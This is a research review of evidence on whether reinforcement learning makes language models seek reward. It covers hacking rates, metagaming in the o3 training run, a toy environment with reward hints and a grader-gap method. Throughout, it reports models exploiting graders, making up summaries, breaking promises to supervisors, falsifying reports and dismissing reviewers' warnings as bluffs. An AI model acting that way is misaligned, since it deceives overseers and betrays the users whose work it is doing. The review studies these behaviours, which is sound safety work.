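Large models tend to hack more after reinforcement learning, but the available comparisons provide little evidence about mathematics. In all four pairs of open models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, the model with more reinforcement learning exploited its instructions or grader more often. The relative increases ranged from 32% to 170%, so a model that had exploited 10% of opportunities would go on to exploit between 13% and 27%.

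The four models were DeepSeek's R1, Mistral's Magistral 1.2, Qwen's QwQ-32B and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think. All were trained with verifiable rewards on mixtures that included both mathematics and coding, and some were also trained with reward models on a broader range of tasks. As far as the paper reports, none was trained mainly on mathematics. R1 exploited 56% more often than its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3. OLMo's increase was the smallest, perhaps because its earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of QwQ-32B and R1.

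One test asked the model to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. A program checked only the format and length of each summary, so a model could pass by making up a summary of the empty file. After reinforcement learning, models more often wrote that they could score well without knowing what the task was. The researchers could not tell whether training had made the models think about this more or only made them more likely to write it down. They also could not tell how much of the exploitation came from hacks rewarded in training and how much from the general style of reasoning that training produces.

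Thaman found the same pattern in closed models. The exploit rate was 0.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.8% for its reasoning model o1. It was 0.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the pattern appears at both companies, one company's training methods are less likely to explain it, but the greater ability of o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could explain part of it. These comparisons also can't separate the effects of accurate and inaccurate grading, because the companies have not published the errors their graders made.

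A search found no study that trained a model only on mathematics with checked answers and then gave it a new opportunity to hack. Researchers have trained many small models this way, but they usually test them for accuracy on more mathematics, where there is little to exploit. Khalifa and colleagues found that hacking spread from the arithmetic puzzles in Countdown-Code to ordinary coding, but their models had learned to hack from a grader they could edit, so the study did not test the effect of rewarding only correct solutions.

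### From later hacking to reward-seeking

All these experiments measure whether a model hacks after training, which is only indirect evidence of whether it seeks reward. The copy of GPT-4o-mini with the higher hacking rate was trained without the instruction that mentioned reward. It may have learned to treat the tests as part of the problem, thinking about test cases and then writing programs that fit them, without reasoning about what would earn reward. Its higher rate is as consistent with that habit as with reward seeking.

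A model that doesn't hack may still be seeking reward. It may not have noticed the loophole, may be unable to use it, or may expect to be caught. The low hacking rate of the Qwen models trained with the loophole closed is evidence against a strong tendency to look for loopholes, but it doesn't show what the models were aiming for.

Some of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings come closer to measuring reward-seeking because they reveal what the grader rewards. In one, the model answers a multiple-choice question after being told that a particular wrong answer will get the most points. In another, it chooses between a harmful action that earns high reward and a better action that doesn't. Averaged over the models, exploitation rose after reinforcement learning in seven of the eight settings, so it must have risen in at least one of these two. Even in these settings, a model might choose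 the high-scoring answer because it treats the information about points as an instruction from the user.

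## Reasoning about the grader in large training runs

Whether a model hacks is weak evidence of what it is aiming for, so some researchers have studied its reasoning instead. In March 2026, OpenAI published a joint study with Apollo Research, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. It follows a model's written reasoning through part of the capability-focused reinforcement learning behind o3, before safety training began.

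The researchers use "metagaming" to mean any reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the prompt's scenario. In one example, the model was given an impossible coding task and reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work, and whether they would catch its workaround for the requirements.

### What changed during the o3 run

The researchers had a language model read the reasoning and flag metagaming. Metagaming became more common on alignment evaluations, such as those that give the model being tested a reason to falsify a safety log, and on capability evaluations, which used hard engineering tasks from OpenAI's internal datasets.

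They also measured how often the model suspected that it was in an alignment test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment evaluations, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. It stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so this suspicion does not explain the increase in metagaming there.

Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in the log task metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The model also did not get much better at telling tests from real use when asked directly, which suggests that its inclination to think about whether it was being tested had changed more than its ability to tell.

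The incentives in the prompt also affected how the model's awareness of being evaluated changed over training. In one test, awareness rose a good deal when the prompt stated that a score above a certain threshold would block the model's deployment. It did not rise in the same way when the prompt stated that a score below the threshold would block deployment.

The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often as training went on. But the rate of observed successful reward hacking in the training environments "remained very low", and misaligned actions on the alignment evaluations showed no clear overall trend. Metagaming also increased during training in more recent OpenAI runs.

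OpenAI suggests that metagaming may help models earn reward in many settings, and that training capable models therefore tends to select for it. This would require attempts in which the model reasons about the grader to earn more reward than attempts in which it doesn't. The study measured how often the model reasoned about graders, but it did not compare the rewards of the two kinds of attempts.

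Safety training had uneven effects. Between the end of the capability run and the released o3, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on the impossible coding task. On a test that gave the model a reason to underperform, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. On the log task it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had begun to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

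### Where the reasoning appeared

The published averages do not break the engineering tasks down by type, but one of the researchers said informally in an online discussion that the model reasoned very little about graders on simple exercises, such as the short programming tasks in Mostly Basic Python Problems. The researcher said it also seldom did so when answering open-ended questions about AI research in a single reply.

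Reasoning about the grader was common when the task was to fix bugs in a codebase. The model considered what hidden tests would check and how the developers had probably built the grader. The researcher's rule of thumb was to imagine a model that had seen only capability tasks with rewarded outcomes, and to ask in which situations it would have benefited from thinking about feedback.

The rule of thumb fits the examples fairly well. A short exercise usually states everything the program must do, while a bug report leaves more for the model to work out. But bug fixing is also harder and takes longer, and either difference could produce the same pattern.

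One critic objected to the concept of metagaming itself, arguing that a prompt comes from some real process and any capable model will form ideas about that process. The critic said the researchers' line between the scenario and what lies outside it exists mainly in the minds of the people who wrote the test. The researcher agreed that the concept needs a better definition but thought it still described something recognisable, such as a model that declines to cheat because a monitor might be watching, even though the task mentions no monitor. The researcher added that the study does not call metagaming harmful in itself.

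In mathematics, a model that thinks "the expected answer is a whole number" may be reasoning about a grader, or only about what the question asks. Researchers who count such remarks have to decide which ones qualify, and with a loose rule they could mistake an increase in careful reading for an increase in reasoning about the grader.

### A toy grading environment

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test for studying the same o3 run. The researchers ask the model for an even number, for example, but include a hint in the prompt that odd numbers earn reward. They call the share of odd answers the gaming rate.

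The late checkpoint, a copy of the model saved near the end of the run, gamed more often than an early one and more often than the released version of o3, which had been through safety training. The result held when the researchers reworded the instructions, though the wording strongly affected the rates.

The model increasingly followed the hint when the researchers labelled the field "score" or "grade", but did not follow it when the label was "cost" or "loss", where lower is better. A blind habit of following hints would not explain this difference. In another version, the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read. The late checkpoint decoded the hint by reasoning alone and then followed it.

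A model might also treat the hint as part of the user's request. The researchers therefore told the model that following the hint would be misaligned and that they did not want the model to do it. The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time, even when warned that a person would review its reasoning. It sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

Commenters disagreed about what kind of reward-seeking this was. One argued that such an obvious hack suggests a model that wants reward on the current task, since a model with a hidden long-term aim would avoid giving itself away. The researcher replied that the model's reasoning was too muddled to support that conclusion. The model often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it or that the developers intended the hack, and its training so far had given it little reason to worry about looking misaligned.

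The toy environment is good evidence that the late checkpoint sometimes put apparent reward ahead of a direct instruction. It provides little evidence about the cause, because the checkpoint had already had a long training run on other tasks.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Written reasoning is an imperfect measure of reward-seeking, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, or mention a grader without being influenced by it. In their July 2026 study, Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what a model believed the grader rewards and observed whether its behaviour changed to match.

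The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, that present the grader's preference as an established fact. They did not state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the statement as a test. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI model acting on the preference, so the model has no example to copy.

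One of the preferences concerns how a Python program builds a list. A list comprehension does it in a single expression, while a for-loop adds the items one at a time. Both work, so a model has little reason to choose one over the other unless somebody has a preference.

Teaching the model only about the grader would leave the result ambiguous. If the documents say that the grader rewards comprehensions, the model may infer that users like them too and write them for the users' sake. The researchers found this happening in early trials. They solved the problem by giving another party the opposite preference and training two copies of the model:

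- The first copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops.
- The second copy learns that the grader prefers for-loops and users prefer comprehensions.

Let $R$ be the share of a copy's programs that have feature $f$, here comprehensions. If $G$ stands for the grader and $D$ for the other party, the grader gap is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

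where $\neg f$ means the opposite feature. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero.

Measuring in percentage points can hide an effect when a feature is already very common. If a model uses comprehensions 98% of the time, that rate can rise by only two points. Apollo Research's full paper therefore also reports the gap in log-odds, using $\ln(R/(1-R))$ in place of each $R$.

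### Testing the method

To test whether the grader gap measures what it should, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. The copy trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the grader was compared with the user.

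The copy trained to please users did less well, slightly favouring the grader over the user on three other evaluations. The researchers attribute this more to the copy than to the method, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and the extra training did move it towards the user. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the method has passed its clearest test only on short tasks.

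The other test used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to reward hack on coding problems. On the list-building choice, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the hacking version. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the hacks the models had learned, so a narrow habit such as editing test files would not explain the difference.

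These two models learned to hack because their grader relied on test files they could change. The result therefore shows that an exploitable grader can produce a model that responds more to its beliefs about graders in general, but it provides no evidence about the effect of an accurate grader.

### The grader gap during the o3 run

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run. They used three choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union law. They trained two copies for each combination, for a total of 36 models per checkpoint.

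Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's advantage over each of the other parties grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps among the other parties changed much less. If training had simply made the model more responsive to any authority in the documents, those gaps should have grown too.

The increase was strong on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but the results were mixed on a set of ordinary programming exercises and on tasks that combined code with an ethical dilemma.

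The promise-keeping task gives the most striking figures. The model needs a certain editing tool to finish its work, but to get the necessary rights it must promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The researchers taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. These are the rates at which the copies broke the promise:

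| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of promise-breaking by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest. It had apparently been acting as though finishing was what counted, as one would expect after a long run of training for capability.

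### Doubts about the grader gap

The late checkpoint also recalled the documents more readily. Its reasoning mentioned them more often than the early checkpoint's, even in attempts of similar length. A later checkpoint might therefore follow the documents more closely without giving more weight to the grader.

Apollo Research tested this by keeping only the attempts that correctly recalled at least one party's preference and got none wrong. The average gap still very probably grew. But on ten of the evaluations, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts, and on several it left none.

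The filter also passes attempts in which a model remembers only the grader's preference and so follows it without facing a conflict. In the four evaluations where the researchers counted whose preferences the models mentioned, the models wrote almost entirely about the grader and almost never about users, leadership or the law. In some attempts, the model did recall both sides before choosing the grader's, but the paper describes its sample transcripts as cherry-picked.

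More training may make a model consider graders more readily, give more weight to their approval, or both. Either change would raise the grader gap. The first would be less worrying, but a model that readily considers graders and acts on that reasoning still fits this reference's definition of reward-seeking.

The result was different in a simpler version of the test, where the researchers stated the competing preferences in the prompt. Both checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the late one did not consistently lean further. With the preferences in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while the gap between the grader and leadership went from 50 to 48. With the preferences in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

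The researchers think the late checkpoint reasoned so much about the test's purpose that its answers no longer reflected the stated preferences. It was also worse at following instructions in general. They acknowledge that the prompt-based tests do little to separate their explanation from the alternative, that reward-seeking did not increase. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers expected reward-seeking to rise, and they trust the method that found a rise over the one that didn't.

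A critic and one of the researchers also disagreed about what the results imply for ordinary use. The critic argued that the faults users notice in current models look like reflexes, because they persist even when the user makes clear that they are unwelcome, whereas a model flexibly pursuing approval would adapt. The researcher pointed to the grader-gap results as evidence that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants. The critic accepted those results but maintained that many everyday faults are still habits. Both could be right, since a long training run can teach a model many habits as well as a tendency to think about graders.

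The evidence for a rising grader gap comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short coding tasks. None of the 14 evaluations was a mathematics task.

### Grader awareness in Claude's training

Anthropic has looked for similar reasoning in its own models and describes the results in the system cards it publishes with new models. According to Apollo Research, early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adjusted their work to suit. A monitor of the model's internal activations also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

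The system card for Claude Fable 5, published in June 2026, reports that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. Anthropic found this using a tool that turns activations into text, and checked the findings with simple classifiers trained on the activations. Most of this reasoning seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work, but in some cases the model seemed to be acting to please the grader it imagined.

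This awareness was concentrated in coding environments where the risk of exploiting the grader was high. Digital Applied (2026), a summary of the system card, reports it in about 24% of training episodes in those environments, including 6% where the model actively exploited what it believed about the grader.

This is the closest thing to a breakdown by grader quality. It fits the argument from grader errors, because awareness was higher where there was more to exploit. But an environment with an exploitable grader may also contain more clues that a grader exists, such as visible test files, and those clues could prompt awareness even if the tests were sound.

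Anthropic also suppressed the model's awareness of the grader by altering its activations while it worked. The model then earned less reward in the high-risk environments. That result comes closer to measuring a skill gap than anything in the o3 studies, because it compares the same model at different levels of awareness.

The loss of reward does not show that awareness helped the model do the tasks correctly. The behaviours that changed were mostly habits of style and presentation that the graders encouraged, and Anthropic does not regard all of them as desirable. An accurate grader may therefore not have given some of the lost reward in the first place. Altering activations can also make a model perform worse in general, which would lower its reward for reasons unrelated to awareness.

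### Low hacking does not mean accurate grading

o3 reasoned more about graders while successful hacking stayed very low. This counts against a simple version of the argument from grader errors, in which a model starts thinking about graders only after hacking has become common. It doesn't rule out the broader argument, because a low rate of observed hacking is compatible with a fair number of grader errors.

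Monitors can miss hacks. The wrong programs that passed the leaky tests in Zhang's study looked like honest work, so a count of hacks might include none of them.

A hacking rate does not count false negatives. The mathematics checker in the earlier illustration rewarded about 5 wrong answers in 1,000 but rejected 84 correct ones, mostly because of how the model had written them. A model that predicted which notation the checker accepts could earn many of those 84 rewards without hacking.

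A few grading errors can also have a disproportionate effect, because DeepSeek's formula most strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard problem. If that success is a rare hack, the update also reinforces any reasoning about the grader that led to it. OpenAI has not published the algorithm behind o3, so the effect there could be quite different.

The o3 study also reports one combined hacking rate for all its training environments, so hacking could have been absent from most of them and fairly common in a few. If those few taught the model to think about graders, the habit could have spread to tasks with accurate graders, including mathematics.

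### Fair tests can reward guessing

Hidden tests could have encouraged grader reasoning even if they graded every program correctly. Suppose a user reports that a program crashes on some dates, and the hidden tests cover every kind of date the program should accept. In one attempt, the model fixes only the dates in the report. In another, it considers what the tests are likely to cover, thinks of 29 February, and fixes that as well. The tests correctly reject the first program and accept the second. Thinking about the tests helped the model write a better program, so training will reinforce that thinking.

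A model could have found the same fault by reasoning about which dates a user might enter. Training with these tests would reinforce that reasoning just as strongly.

Other hidden tests look fair but reject correct programs. Suppose the report does not say what the program should do with an empty date, and the tests require it to return nothing. A program that shows an error message meets the report equally well but fails the tests. The person who wrote them might never notice this false negative. A model that guesses what the tester had in mind gets more reward than one that makes a different sensible choice.

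Both situations would make a model think about hidden tests, and neither would count as hacking, but only the first involves accurate grading. The o3 studies do not report how often each occurred, so they cannot show how much of the increase in reasoning about the grader came from accurate tests.

Hard competition problems in mathematics could help separate the explanations. Like difficult bug fixes, they take long reasoning and many attempts fail, but like simple Python exercises, they state exactly what the answer should be. Reasoning about the grader should be common on these problems if difficulty causes it, and rare if unstated requirements do. The informal account from the o3 run covers bug fixing and simple exercises but not competition mathematics.

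### If mathematics alone had produced these results

Suppose a developer trained a model only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, used a carefully checked answer key and gave the model no access to files. Suppose also that regular audits found almost no wrong verdicts, yet grader reasoning and the grader gap rose as they did in the o3 run. Grader errors could then explain very little of the increase, which would seriously weaken the argument from equal reward.

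The rise in the grader gap would matter more than the rise in grader reasoning, because a model might think about a grader as a way of catching mistakes and still do what the user wants when that conflicts with what the grader rewards. If the model more often chose what the grader rewards over what the user wants after training only on accurately graded mathematics, accurate grading would not have been enough to keep it from becoming more reward-seeking.

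OpenAI does not report how much of the o3 run was mathematics or how reasoning about the grader changed on mathematics problems, and a search found no such breakdown for any other large run. The increase could have come entirely from coding tasks with flawed or incomplete tests, or mathematics could have contributed much of it.
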